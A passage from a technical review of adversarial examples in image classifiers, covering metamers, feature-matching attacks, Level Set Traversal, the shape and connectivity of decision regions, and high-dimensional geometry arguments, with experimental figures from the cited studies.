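This is compatible with perfect accuracy because the task has a lot of redundancy. Suppose a classifier ignores 60 of the 100 coordinates and computes the distance from the centre with the other 40. The computed distance is then about 6.3 instead of 10 for a typical point on the outer sphere, and at most 1 for any point on the inner sphere. A threshold of 2 still separates the two groups almost perfectly. Jacobsen and colleagues cite a study by Gilmer and colleagues in which networks of a different type learned to ignore up to 60% of the coordinates on this kind of task, with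 practically no loss of accuracy.

As a comparison, Jacobsen and colleagues trained a second classifier that received only the nuisance variables of the finished network. It also reached 100% accuracy, and it did not make the same mistakes on the slice through the metamer. They concluded that the failure did not come from a shortage of training data. The missing information was present in outputs that the original classifier did not use. (The second classifier may have weaknesses of its own, since the attack was aimed at the first.)

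On MNIST, the nuisance variables (the network's outputs other than the logits) largely determined what the images looked like. Jacobsen and colleagues held the logits of a digit fixed and moved its nuisance variables in small steps towards those of another digit. The image gradually turned into the other digit while all ten logits stayed the same, and this worked for almost any pair of classes. A separate classifier that saw only the nuisance variables misclassified 0.34% of the test digits, compared with 0.39% for the network itself. The logits and the nuisance variables therefore both encode the digit's identity, but the network's label depends only on the logits. Jacobsen and colleagues attribute this to the cross-entropy loss, which trains the logits to predict the label but does not restrict the nuisance variables.

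In an ordinary digit the two copies agree, so a test set of ordinary digits can't reveal the problem. Metameric sampling makes them disagree, which is also its main limitation. Jacobsen and colleagues point out that the samples would follow the distribution of real images only if the logits and nuisance variables were statistically independent, and they aren't, because they contain copies of the same information. The sampled digits are therefore unlike anything in the training data in at least this respect. But they still look like ordinary digits to people, so they have a correct label, which the network gets wrong.

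The ImageNet version of the network picked the wrong top label for 29.5% of the validation photographs, close to two ordinary networks of the time, VGG19 (28.7%) and ResNet-18 (30.4%), but worse than ResNet-50 (24.7%). Combining the logits of one photograph with the nuisance variables of another gave the same result as for digits. The samples looked like the photograph that had supplied the nuisance variables, occasionally with coloured blotches, but had exactly the same 1,000 logits as the other photograph. The softmax probabilities were also identical, because they depend only on the logits, so a user who saw only the network's full output could not tell the two pictures apart.

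### Matching features in ordinary networks

An invertible network is an unusual design, and one could object that its logits ignore so much only because the other outputs are available to hold it. Jacobsen and colleagues answered this by attacking ResNet-152, a standard ImageNet network without an inverse. They recorded the logits of one photograph and then changed the pixels of another to minimise the average squared difference between the two sets of logits,

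(1/1,000) · Σₖ (F(x)ₖ − F(x*)ₖ)²,

where F(x)ₖ is the k-th logit of the first photograph and F(x*)ₖ is the same logit of the altered one.

They put no limit on the size of the change and ran 3,000 optimisation steps for each image, whereas metameric sampling needs only one backward pass. The altered photographs again kept their own appearance, and their logits approximately matched those of an unrelated picture.

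This technique comes from Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, who used it on hidden layers and kept the changes small. They start with a source image xₛ and a guide image x_g that shows something else. If φ(x) stands for the activations at a chosen layer, they look for the image x′ that minimises

‖φ(x′) − φ(x_g)‖₂², subject to ‖x′ − xₛ‖∞ < δ.

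They usually set δ to 10 of the 255 brightness steps, which is hardly visible. The search doesn't use the class labels. Even so, when they matched the last hidden layer of CaffeNet, an ImageNet network, for 100 random pairs of images, the network never gave the source's label, and it gave the guide's label in 95% of cases. For the other networks they tested, that figure was between 97% and 100%.

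The altered images matched the guide in more than their label. For 71% of them, the three training images with the most similar activations were the same three as for the guide. Sabour and colleagues also checked whether the activations in that layer looked abnormal, and found nothing that marked the altered images as artificial. For example, when they fitted a simple statistical model to the natural images around the guide, the altered images fitted it well too.

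It is debatable how much these experiments add to what was known about over-sensitivity. An ordinary targeted attack can already make a network label a picture of a dog "ostrich" with a faint change. The altered dog then shares a label with every real ostrich photograph, and it is not surprising that, with enough effort, it can match the logits of one as well. Like any misclassified image when the change has no bound, the ResNet-152 images can count as either fault, depending on the picture they are compared with. The new finding is that the two pictures agree closely on all 1,000 logits, or on thousands of hidden activations, and not just on the top class. The experiments therefore answer the objection about invertible networks, but they do not isolate a fault that a network could have without being over-sensitive.

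Sabour and colleagues also tested the feature-matched images on networks other than the one they had used in the search. Those networks misclassified 54% of the images on average, but usually didn't give them the guide's label, so they evidently didn't confuse the same two pictures.

### Showing the images to people

Whether two images differ in a way that matters depends on the oracle, and researchers had mostly checked this by looking at examples themselves. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) instead ran controlled experiments with both images and sounds.

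The word "metamer" comes from the study of colour vision, where it describes lights that have different mixtures of wavelengths but look identical because they have the same effect on the three types of colour receptor in the eye. Feather and colleagues apply the idea to one layer of a network. They record the layer's activations for a natural image, then adjust random noise by gradient descent until it produces nearly the same activations at that layer. Because each layer depends only on the one before, the later layers and the final label then match too.

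Starting from noise avoids a problem with feature matching, where a search that starts from a picture of a dog is likely to end with something that looks like a dog. Noise belongs to no class, so whatever people recognise in the metamer must come from the matched activations. If the layer's activations preserve the information people use to recognise a chair, the metamer of a chair should still look like one.

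Feather and colleagues required that people put the metamer in the right category, not that it look identical to the original. A person can see that two chairs differ while agreeing that both are chairs, and training a network only to name objects does not require it to preserve that difference. The researchers also kept a metamer only if its activations matched the original's far better than the activations of two random training images match each other, and if the network gave it the same label as the original.

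In the main experiment, 22 people saw natural images and metamers from successive layers of five ImageNet networks. A burst of visual noise followed each image, and then the participant clicked on one of 16 icons, such as a dog or an aeroplane. A second experiment with 21 people used five more networks, trained on larger collections of images. For all ten networks, people's recognition of the metamers fell from the early layers to the late ones. Early metamers closely resembled the original image. Metamers from the last layers looked like noise, and people identified them at close to the chance rate of one in 16, or about 6%. The networks recognised these metamers as accurately as natural photographs. The participants' wrong answers showed no reliable pattern, so the metamers did not systematically look like some other object.

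For sounds, 20 people listened to two-second clips of speech and typed the word they heard in the middle, choosing from a list of 793. The clips were metamers from two networks trained to recognise words. People again recognised far fewer words when the metamers came from later layers, and the late metamers sounded like noise. Guessing would be right about once in 793 tries, so scores would have been clearly above chance if the words had been partly audible.

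The oracle would give most of these late metamers the garbage label, so they are not strictly invariance-based adversarial examples. They show a broader mismatch, in which the images that produce the same output as a photograph of a chair include both pictures of other objects, as Jacobsen and colleagues found, and images with no recognizable object.

Feather and colleagues checked several other explanations. The activations generally matched closely, with correlations near 1, and the small differences in match quality did not predict which metamers people could recognise, so poor matching was not the cause. Other optimisation methods changed how the metamers looked without making them much easier to recognise. Favouring smooth images during the search helped somewhat, but the results remained much less recognisable than photographs. Training on images with altered textures, which makes networks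 rely more on shape, made no difference.

The problem persisted in networks trained without labels. Feather and colleagues tested four self-supervised networks, which learn to give similar activations to different crops of the same picture. People recognised some metamers from these networks' intermediate layers more often than those from supervised networks, but recognition still approached chance at the final layers. A loss based on class labels therefore can't be the only cause, although a self-supervised loss also rewards a kind of invariance.

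Failing this test is more informative than passing it. A network that only copied its input from layer to layer would produce recognisable metamers but could not classify anything. Feather and colleagues also note that their search may not sample the pre-image evenly. Even so, a single unrecognisable metamer shows that the network responds to noise as it does to a chair. Uneven sampling could, however, distort comparisons between networks if the search found unrecognisable metamers more easily for one network than for another.

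### Networks with more recognisable metamers

The clearest improvement came from adversarial training, in which a network learns from images that an attacker has altered within a small bound. Feather and colleagues tested five adversarially trained vision networks with different designs and bounds. People recognised the metamers of all five significantly more often than those of ordinary networks. Training with random changes of the same size did not have this effect. Metamers from late layers were still harder to recognise than photographs. Also, with only 16 options, people can often guess correctly from a badly distorted image.

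The results for sound were similar but more mixed. When the attacker altered the sound wave, recognition improved for four of the five networks. The gain was larger when the attacker altered the cochleagram, a picture of the sound's frequencies over time that is modeled on the inner ear and forms the networks' first layer.

It was not obvious in advance that adversarial training would help, because it teaches a network to keep its label when an image changes slightly and does not directly address very different images that already share a label. The bounded tests by Tramèr and colleagues showed that adversarially trained networks are not less invariant by every measure.

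A network's robustness was a poor predictor of how recognisable its metamers were. Among 26 vision networks, the two had a correlation of 0.73, but mostly because the adversarially trained networks scored higher on both. In a separate set of 25 networks, all adversarially trained, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant.

Two variants of AlexNet withstood small adversarial changes about equally well, and better than the standard AlexNet, but differed in how often people recognised their metamers. The first blurs its activations slightly before each step that reduces their resolution, which prevents fine patterns from turning into false coarse ones. The second begins with fixed filters modelled on the primary visual cortex and had noise added to their responses during training. People recognised the first network's metamers much more often, mainly those from the middle layers.

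Other common tests did not predict the results either. Networks that coped better with unusual images, such as line drawings and silhouettes, did not have more recognisable metamers. Feather and colleagues also found no significant relationship between how recognisable a network's metamers were and how well it predicted brain activity, after correcting for the number of comparisons. Three of the first five networks they tested had ranked first, second and fourth on a public benchmark for such predictions.

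### Are the ignored features specific to each network?

A metamer may be unrecognisable because the network ignores features that any system trained on the same task would ignore, or because it ignores features that only it ignores. Feather and colleagues tested this by showing each network's metamers to all the others. Other networks, like people, generally failed to recognise the late metamers of a standard ResNet-50 and of the self-supervised networks. Metamers from adversarially trained networks were more recognisable to both other networks and people.

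Feather and colleagues compared how often people and other networks recognised metamers generated from 219 layers of vision networks and 144 layers of sound networks. The two rates were strongly correlated for both vision and sound. If all networks ignored the same features, they should have recognised one another's metamers. The researchers concluded that much of the mismatch between networks and people consists of invariances peculiar to a single network. They interpret the benefit of adversarial training as the removal of some of these invariances.

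Another possibility is that every recognition system, including each human brain, has such peculiarities. Nobody can test this directly, because computing a person's metamers would require complete access to their brain's responses. Feather and colleagues argue against it. They say recognition doesn't require these peculiarities, because changes in training and design made them much smaller in networks.

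If the ignored features differ between networks, matching several networks at once should produce better images. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (Lukas, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea. The search adjusts an image for ten steps to match the activations of one network, then moves to the next network in a group of three or four, for 40,000 steps in total. The study compared convolutional networks, which apply small filters across the image, with vision transformers, which divide the image into patches and combine information from all of them.

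Late metamers made from a single network were unrecognisable, as before. Those made to match four convolutional networks at once stayed recognisable, even from layers about 80% of the way through. This is good evidence that the four networks differ in what they ignore. If they all ignored exactly the same changes, matching all four would restrict the image no more than matching one. Late metamers made from a group of ordinary transformers were not recognisable. Those networks may share more of their invariances, or the search may work less well on them.

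The evidence from Lukas and colleagues is weaker than that of Feather and colleagues because they tested recognition with other networks instead of people. About 25 networks classified each metamer, and the score is how often they gave the label of the original image. The average was 48% for early layers, 55% for middle layers and 42% for late ones, whereas most of the team's previous experiments had given less than 20% for late layers. But early metamers ought to have scored highest, since they look most like the original. Lukas and colleagues suggest that slight noise in an image can mislead the judging networks even when people see the object clearly. If so, the score partly measures the over-sensitivity of the judging networks. The same problem appears with groups of adversarially trained transformers, whose metamers looked natural but often misled other networks.

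*MAME*, by Kamao, Ono and colleagues (2025), directly measures which changes people fail to notice, rather than computing a network's metamers and showing them to people. Kamao and colleagues took an adversarially trained ResNet-50 and picked three directions of change in each of three layers (early, middle and late). The directions describe the overall mixture of patterns in an image, regardless of where each pattern appears. While looking at a fixed point, eight participants saw an original image and an altered one beside that point in quick succession. They then saw one of the two again and said which it was. The computer made the next change smaller after two correct answers in a row and larger after a mistake, to find the size that people could only just detect.

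People needed larger changes to notice a difference along the early-layer directions than along the later ones. Kamao and colleagues confirmed this with several measures of image similarity, because the scales of the three layers are not directly comparable. Every change was designed to alter the network's activations, so the experiment finds differences that the network detects and people miss, whereas Feather and colleagues looked for the reverse. The early layers can therefore do worst in one study and the late layers in the other without contradiction. Because Kamao and colleagues used a single network to choose the directions, their results can't show whether other networks use features that one network ignores.

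## The shape of the regions a network assigns to each class

In an over-sensitive network, the edge of the region assigned to a class runs very close to ordinary photographs, while in an under-sensitive network the region extends over pictures that people would put in another class. The same region can have both problems. Researchers have examined the shape of these regions near a single image, by taking derivatives there, and over long distances, by following lines, paths and surfaces from one image to another.

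### Directions around one image

The gradient of a score is perpendicular to the level set, which contains all the inputs with the same score. Suppose a smooth curve γ(t) stays inside the level set of a score g. The score is constant along the curve, so its rate of change is zero:

∇g(γ(t)) · γ′(t) = 0.

The curve therefore runs at right angles to the gradient. Balasubramanian and colleagues also prove that wherever the gradient is not zero, the level set is a smooth surface of d − 1 dimensions, where d is the number of input values. For an ImageNet-sized input, the surface has 150,527 dimensions.

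The directions along this surface, called tangent directions, leave the score unchanged only to first order. For example, the level sets of the score x₁² + x₂² are circles. At the point (1, 0), the gradient points along the first axis, so a move along the second axis is tangent. A move of 0.1 raises the score from 1 to 1.01, but a move of 1 doubles it. The circle curves away from the straight line, and the error grows with the square of the step. An algorithm that follows a level set over a long distance therefore has to take short steps and recompute the gradient.

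In a ReLU network, the gradient is constant within each linear piece but changes between pieces. Balasubramanian and colleagues point out that if a straight line crosses n pieces, there are typically d − n directions at right angles to every gradient along it, where d is the number of input dimensions. If d is about 150,500, a line crossing 1,000 pieces still leaves about 149,500 such directions. Long straight lines of constant score are therefore plausible, though the count doesn't show where they lead.

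### The most and least sensitive directions

When a network has several outputs, their gradients form the rows of a matrix called the Jacobian. For an input change of length 1, the largest singular value of this matrix, σ_max, is the greatest distance the output can move, and the smallest, σ_min, is the least. Balasubramanian and colleagues associate a large σ_max with over-sensitivity and a small σ_min with under-sensitivity. The ratio σ_max/σ_min is the condition number.

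The matrix diag(10, 0.1) multiplies the first input by 10 and the second by 0.1, so its condition number is 100. Dividing the matrix by 10 gives diag(1, 0.01), which no longer amplifies either input, but its response to the second is ten times weaker. Multiplying the original matrix by 10 gives diag(100, 1), which leaves the second input unchanged but multiplies the first by 100. As long as the condition number stays at 100, reducing the over-sensitivity to the first input worsens the under-sensitivity to the second, and vice versa.

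But the condition number need not stay at 100. The matrix diag(1, 1) is neither over-sensitive nor under-sensitive, so a training method that changes the ratio of the matrix's singular values, and not just its scale, could reduce both faults.

The argument also requires as many outputs as inputs. An ImageNet classifier has far fewer logits than inputs, so its smallest response over all input directions is always zero, and the condition number can't be used to distinguish good classifiers from bad ones. The size of the largest response is not very informative either, because rescaling the logits changes it without changing the labels.

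A more basic limitation is that the matrix contains no information about the oracle. The design diag(10, 0.1) is sensible if people label points by the first input alone, but if they use only the second, it has both faults, like the two-feature model.

Any measure of sensitivity therefore depends on which directions the researcher tests. Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani (2026), in *Beyond Activation Alignment*, make this choice explicit. They pick a family of small changes, such as smooth deformations of an image, use the Jacobian to calculate how strongly a layer responds to each, and average the squared responses over a set of images. Two networks with similar sensitivity to one family of changes can differ in their sensitivity to another.

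They applied the method to ResNet-18 networks for CIFAR-10, some trained normally and others with one of three kinds of adversarial training. They used some of the images and networks to compute deformations that one group of networks responds to more than another, then tested these on the rest. The deformations separated the normally trained networks from each adversarially trained group better than random deformations did, but they hardly separated two of the adversarially trained groups from each other. Adversarial training thus changes local sensitivity in a consistent way. However, these averages describe only very small changes, so they can't show whether a network still gives the same label when an image of a goose has been turned into one of a dog.

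### Level Set Traversal

Balasubramanian and colleagues designed an algorithm for such large changes, which they call Level Set Traversal. It starts from a source photograph, for example of a goose, and moves towards a target photograph of another class, for example a Scottish terrier, while the network goes on labelling the image "goose". It needs only gradients, so unlike metameric sampling it works on ordinary networks. Each iteration has six steps:

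1. Subtract the current image from the target. The result, Δx, is the desired move.
2. Compute the gradient g of the cross-entropy loss for the source's label.
3. Remove the part of Δx that lies along the gradient, which leaves Δx − (g · Δx / ‖g‖²) g.
4. Move by a small fraction η of what is left.
5. Add a small step against the gradient, of at most ε per pixel value, to win back any confidence lost to curvature.
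6. Stop if the confidence in the source's label has fallen more than δ below its starting value. Otherwise begin again from the new image.

Suppose the gradient is (3, 4) and the desired move is (5, 0). Then g · Δx = 15 and ‖g‖² = 25, so the part along the gradient is 0.6 · (3, 4) = (1.8, 2.4). Subtracting this from the desired move leaves (3.2, −2.4). This step is at right angles to the gradient, because 3 · 3.2 − 4 · 2.4 = 0, and it still moves towards the target.

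For ImageNet, they set η to 0.01, ε to 0.002 (about half of one brightness step out of 255) and δ to 0.2, and ran up to 400 iterations. With a standard ResNet-50, the final image looked like the terrier, and the network had labelled every image along the way "goose" with very high confidence. They repeated this with about 1,000 source photographs and five random targets for each. The average root-mean-square (RMS) distance between the final images and their targets was only 0.008, or two brightness steps.

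Step 3 removes so little that the algorithm approaches its target about as fast as it would without that step. If step 3 removed nothing, each iteration would cover 1% of the remaining distance, leaving 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, after 100 iterations. In a separate test on 500 images, the average distance from the target was 0.141 after 100 iterations, 0.052 after 200 and 0.019 after 300. Each figure is about 37% of the one before. Almost all of the difference between two photographs must therefore lie at right angles to the gradient, and the algorithm moves nearly straight to its target.

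Step 5 is small, but omitting it raised the average final distance from 0.008 to 0.093 and left the results visibly different from the targets. A step one tenth of the usual size was enough to bring the results close to the targets again.

### Straight lines and triangles

The algorithm's path consists of hundreds of small steps. Balasubramanian and colleagues also drew a straight line from each source to its end point and measured the network's confidence in the source's class at points along it. For the standard ResNet-50, the average confidence was 0.96, compared with 0.99 on the source photographs. Confidence dropped sharply just beyond the end point.

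To look beyond single lines, they tested 66 evenly spaced mixtures of the three images at the corners of a triangle, with the source at one corner and two end points at the others. The table gives the averages for standard and adversarially trained versions of a ResNet-50 and of DeiT-S, a small vision transformer. The adversarial training used an ℓ∞ bound of 4/255.

| Network | RMS distance from target | Largest change to a pixel value | Confidence at source | Confidence on lines | Confidence in triangles |
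|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard | 0.008 | 0.046 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.56 |
| ResNet-50, adversarial training | 0.029 | 0.746 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| DeiT-S, standard | 0.011 | 0.116 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| DeiT-S, adversarial training | 0.046 | 0.821 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.59 |

The adversarially trained ResNet-50 stays confident over much more of the triangle than the standard one, even though it is less confident at the source. Part of this could be an artefact, because its end points stay further from their targets, which makes it easier to stay confident across the triangle. Stopping the algorithm early also leaves the end points further away, and the standard network's triangle confidence was 0.91 after 100 iterations, 0.70 after 200 and 0.61 after 300. But after 200 iterations its end points were further from their targets (0.052) than those of the adversarially trained network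 (0.029), and its triangle confidence was still well below that network's 0.83, so distance alone, at least by this measure, doesn't explain the gap. For DeiT-S the comparison goes the other way, so these two pairs of networks don't establish a general rule.

Ordinary targeted attacks give a very different result on straight lines. Balasubramanian and colleagues slightly altered photographs of one class so that the standard ResNet-50 assigned them to another, then drew lines from the altered images to real photographs of that target class. In the earlier example, one end of the line would be a slightly altered terrier and the other a real goose, and the network would classify both as "goose". Across 1,000 pairs, the median confidence in the target class was high at both ends and almost zero in between.

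Two nearly identical pictures of a terrier, both labelled "goose", can therefore differ in whether confidence stays high along the straight line to a picture of a real goose. This is probably because the ordinary attack fits its change to a single picture, while Level Set Traversal builds up its change as the picture turns from goose into terrier. Level Set Traversal also averages the small steps against the gradient over many iterations, and Balasubramanian and colleagues attribute the straight connections to this smoothing.

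They describe the resulting shape as star-like, meaning that it has a centre from which the straight line to any other point in the shape stays inside it. The shape is a superlevel set, the set of all inputs to which the network gives at least a stated confidence in one class. They imagine the source photograph in the middle and arms reaching towards photographs of every other class, perhaps one arm for each such photograph.

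The superlevel set as a whole is not star-like around these photographs, because it also contains the altered terriers from the ordinary attack, and the straight lines from the photographs to those terriers leave the set. Balasubramanian and colleagues therefore claim only a star-like substructure, made up of the arms their algorithm finds. They sampled five arms per source, out of an enormous number. A triangle is a two-dimensional slice of a space with 150,528 dimensions, so a high average over triangles gives almost no information about volume. The confidence can also dip between the points they tested.

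### Does the end point show under-sensitivity?

For the standard ResNet-50, the largest difference in any pixel value between the end point and the target photograph averages 0.046, or about 12/255. This is close to the 10/255 limit that Sabour and colleagues used for changes that are hard to see, so the end point is an ordinary adversarial example relative to its target.

This is because 0.99⁴⁰⁰, or 1.8%, of the original difference between source and target remains after 400 iterations, ignoring the small effect of the projection. The rest of the difference between the final image and the target comes from step 5, which makes a series of small changes that all raise the confidence in the source's label. This amounts to a targeted attack on the target photograph. Szegedy and colleagues had already made small changes to photographs of various objects that led AlexNet to label them all "ostrich",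 so it was known in substance that every photograph of a terrier is close to an image that the network labels "goose".

As with any misclassified image, whether this picture shows over-sensitivity or under-sensitivity depends on the image it is compared with. Compared with the goose, it shows under-sensitivity. The experiment adds a path between the two images. Somewhere along it people would stop seeing a goose, while the network's confidence stays near its starting value.

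That constancy could mean that the network ignores the difference between a goose and a terrier, or that it responds to the terrier and the added perturbation cancels the response. The runs without step 5 suggest that both happen. The average distance between source and target, extrapolated back from the first 100 iterations, is roughly 0.39. Without step 5 the algorithm still reduced this to 0.093, about three quarters of the way to the target, before the confidence fell too far or the iterations ran out. The network evidently tolerates a large change with little compensation, although step 3 still removes whatever lies along the gradient, but reaching the target takes an active push towards the old label.

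For the adversarially trained networks, the end points lie far outside the bound used in training. In the ResNet-50, the largest change to a pixel value averages 0.746, or 190/255, while the training bound was 4/255. The images still resemble their targets, with an average difference of 0.057 on LPIPS, a measure of visual difference based on a neural network's activations. For the adversarially trained DeiT-S, the average LPIPS is 0.219, and traces of the source are visible. No panel of people labelled any of these images, so the claim that the oracle's label has changed rests on measures like LPIPS and the researchers' own inspection. The change in label is hardly in doubt for the standard networks, but it is less certain for the images with visible traces of two animals.

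### One piece or many?

The paths also bear on the older question of whether the inputs with one label form a single connected region or many separate ones. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017), in *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, tested this with a search that first tries the straight line between two images with the same label. If the line leaves the region, the search takes the midpoint, makes the smallest change to it that restores the label, and repeats the procedure on each half.

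They applied it to CaffeNet with three kinds of image pairs, 1,000 of each. The first kind consisted of two ordinary photographs with the same predicted label. In the second, one of the two was a photograph of a different class that they had perturbed to get that label, and in the third it was random noise perturbed in the same way. They found a path for every pair, and the paths were nearly straight. The paths for the second kind already connected a photograph to an adversarial image of another class, six years before Level Set Traversal. In the later work, confidence also stays high along the path, and a single straight line can reach the end points.

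The regions a network assigns to each class are not convex. In a convex region, every mixture of images from the region would also lie inside it. A mixture of two random photographs with the same predicted label kept that label about 80% of the time, but a mixture of five or more usually lost it.

A theorem by Nguyen and colleagues, cited by Beise, Dias Da Cruz and Schröder (2018) in *On decision regions of narrow deep neural networks*, guarantees that every region is connected in networks that meet three conditions. No layer can be wider than the one before it, starting from the input. The weight matrices must have full rank, and the activation function must be continuous, strictly increasing and able to take any real value.

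Working backwards from the logits shows why. The logit vectors in which a given class is highest form a convex set, which is connected. Under the stated conditions, the activation function has a continuous inverse, so undoing it keeps a connected set connected. The inputs that a full-rank matrix maps from a wider layer into a connected set also form a connected set. Repeating these steps layer by layer leads to a connected region of input images. This guarantee is also a limitation, because the region stays connected even if the true class consists of separate clusters.

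The theorem does not cover most image classifiers. A ReLU has no inverse, and the first layer of ResNet-50 is wider than the image. The evidence for these networks has to come from experiments.

Vrabel, Shem-Ur and colleagues (2024), in *Input Space Mode Connectivity in Deep Neural Networks*, looked for paths between images on which the loss stays low, a stricter condition than keeping the label. They mixed two photographs of the same class in varying proportions, moving in a straight line from one to the other, and found the mixture with the highest loss for GoogLeNet, an ImageNet network. They then lowered that loss by making small changes to the mixture at right angles to the line. The loss stayed below 0.001 along a new path through the adjusted mixture. The detour was barely visible, changing pixels by at most 1–5% of the largest pixel value.

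When one end of the path was an adversarial image, such as a revolver altered so that GoogLeNet classified it as a golf ball, a single detour left new peaks on both halves of the path, and the researchers had to repeat the procedure on each. They also measured the highest loss on 5,000 straight lines between two real photographs and 5,000 between a real photograph and an adversarial image. The medians were 1.79 and 5.99, which correspond to probabilities of about 17% and 0.25% for the class at the worst point. This agrees with the collapse that Balasubramanian and colleagues saw on ResNet-50. But the repeated detours show that the adversarial image is still connected to the rest of the region, because a bent path can reach it without leaving the region as a straight line does.

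Vrabel and colleagues used the peaks to detect attacks. Their detector computes the loss along the line from each test image to a reference photograph of the predicted class, and a separate classifier uses this curve and the logits to label the image as adversarial or not. On CIFAR-10, it was right 93.7% of the time for the Carlini and Wagner attack, compared with 86.8% for the best earlier detector they tested. For the one-step FGSM attack, it was right only 69.8% of the time, compared with 99.6% for the best alternative.

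They also found low-loss paths in an untrained network with random weights. They conjecture that such paths are a general property of spaces with many dimensions, and sketch a proof based on percolation theory, the study of when randomly placed patches join into one connected cluster. If they are right, connected regions are weak evidence of what a network has learned.

### Holes in a region

A region can be in one piece and still have a hole, as a ring does. A loop around the hole can't shrink to a point without leaving the ring. In *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers*, Swaminathan and Akgün (2026) searched for such holes. They used the path search of Fawzi and colleagues to join four images with the same predicted label into a loop, then tried to stretch a surface across the loop that stayed inside the region.

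The surface is a mesh of four-sided patches. A program checks the label at a grid of points on each patch. If a point has the wrong label, the program splits the patch into four and moves any wrongly labelled new corners back into the region. It accepts a patch when all the grid points have the right label, or when the corners have the right label and no two of them differ by more than about half a brightness step per pixel.

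The procedure filled all 6,000 loops tested, 1,000 for each of six ImageNet networks, including a ResNet-50 and two transformers. Depending on the network, between 6.5% and 41.5% of the loops needed no splitting, while others needed thousands of patches.

To check that the method could detect holes, Swaminathan and Akgün also tried it on an artificial region with a known hole. When the radius of the hole was half a brightness step or more, the program could not fill a loop around it. When the radius was a quarter of a step or less, the program missed the hole and wrongly accepted the surface. It could also miss holes of that size in a real network, although the limit may differ there.

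The finished surfaces can also include points with the wrong label. Swaminathan and Akgün rechecked the surfaces for two loops in one of the transformers at 8,450 points and found six such points, all inside patches that the program had accepted because they were tiny. Points on a surface may not be displayable images either, because the program lets pixel values go outside the normal range. The results are consistent with the regions having no holes, but they don't prove it.

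The loops were easier to fill in trained networks. On CIFAR-100 (like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes), the program filled all 2,000 loops in trained networks but only 877 of 1,520 in networks with random weights. An untrained network gives almost every image the same label, so the researchers first subtracted the average of each logit to get a useful variety of regions. This adjustment changes the regions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training.

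These findings are compatible with over-sensitivity, because a region can be in one piece, without holes, and still have an edge within a brightness step of every photograph in it. But the experiments are evidence against the idea that adversarial examples sit in isolated pockets that a defence could find and fill one at a time.

### Where the boundary curves

Fawzi and colleagues also measured how the boundary curves near 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. For each image, they found the nearest boundary point and calculated the curvature there in every tangent direction. In both small networks they tested, LeNet and NiN, the boundary was almost flat in most directions and clearly curved in only a few.

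The boundary curved along largely the same directions near different images. The researchers computed these directions from 100 training images and found that the boundary near new images was also far more curved along them than along random directions. The most curved directions looked like small patches of stripes. The label depended mainly on the curved directions. Noise confined to the 200 most curved directions changed LeNet's labels much more often than noise of the same size in the remaining 2,872.

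They then measured how much of the length of various changes lies within those 200 directions.

| Type of change | LeNet | NiN |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Difference between two random images | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Adversarial perturbation | 0.64 | 0.60 |

The value for random noise matches the geometric prediction of √(200/3,072), or about 0.26. Adversarial perturbations fall disproportionately within the sensitive directions, as expected. Surprisingly, the difference between two real images lies even less within those directions than random noise does. This fits the finding that Level Set Traversal moves almost straight towards its target, and it suggests how one network can be both over-sensitive and under-sensitive. The network responds strongly to a small set of patterns that make up little of the difference between two pictures, and weakly to most of the rest.

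A small share of a large difference can still be enough to tell two pictures apart. *The Robustness of Deep Networks* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2017) reports that the average perturbation needed to fool CaffeNet and GoogLeNet is about 100 times shorter than a typical image. The 10% of a full-sized difference that falls in the sensitive directions is therefore much longer than an entire adversarial perturbation. A network that relies on these directions can classify well, but an attacker can fool it with a small perturbation along them.

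The flatness of the boundary also explains why attackers can succeed using only a small fraction of the possible directions. When the boundary is nearly flat, the component of the shortest adversarial perturbation that lies within m random directions of a d-dimensional input has about √(m/d) of the full length. According to the same review, an attacker confined to those directions therefore needs a perturbation about √(d/m) times as long as the smallest possible one. For an ImageNet-sized input, an attacker restricted to a random 1% of the dimensions needs a perturbation only about ten times as long as the smallest one.

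### Distance in many dimensions

These measurements don't explain why the boundary is so close. One proposed explanation is that in a space with many dimensions, every point is close to any set that isn't extremely small. In *Adversarial Spheres* (2018), their study of the two concentric spheres, Gilmer and colleagues proved that if a classifier gets a small fixed fraction of the points on a sphere wrong, the average distance from a point on the sphere to the nearest error is at most on the order of 1/√n, where n is the dimension.

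Suppose the sphere has a radius of 1 and 100 dimensions, and the classifier gets 1% of its points wrong. The errors are as far as possible from the other points when they form a single cap at one pole. Each coordinate of a random point is typically about 1/√100 = 0.1 in size, and only 1% of points have a value above about 0.23. The cap therefore begins at a height of about 0.23. A typical point has a height close to zero, so it needs to move only about 0.23 to reach the cap. By comparison, two random points are about 1.41 apart. In 10,000 dimensions, the same error rate puts the average point within about 0.023 of a misclassified point.

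The theorem applies to every classifier, so on this task the only way to increase the distance to the nearest error is to make fewer errors. But it assumes the data cover the sphere evenly. Photographs occupy a tiny, irregular part of the space of possible images, so the theorem doesn't give a distance for them.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, apply a related idea to real networks. They study all the images to which a network gives a class a probability above 0.9. To sample this region, they start from random noise and follow the gradient until the probability passes 0.9. They then measure in how many directions the samples vary, using the participation ratio

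(λ₁ + λ₂ + … )² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … ),

where the λs are the variances along the samples' principal directions. The ratio equals 1 if the samples all lie on one line, and equals the full dimension if they vary equally in every direction.

For a standard CIFAR-10 network, the ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, while for photographs of a single class it was about 10. CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, showed the same contrast. For captions such as "a photo of a bedroom", the ratio was above 135,000 out of a possible 150,528, and it was about the same for a caption made of random letters.

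They argue that a region spread over so many directions must come close to every image, and illustrate this with randomly placed ellipsoids. For an ellipsoid with d dimensions in a D-dimensional space, the expected squared distance from a random image includes the term (D − d)/6, because each missing dimension contributes 1/6, the average squared difference between two random pixel values. In the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10, the squared distance is about 500 for an ellipsoid with few dimensions and about 50 for one with all 3,072.

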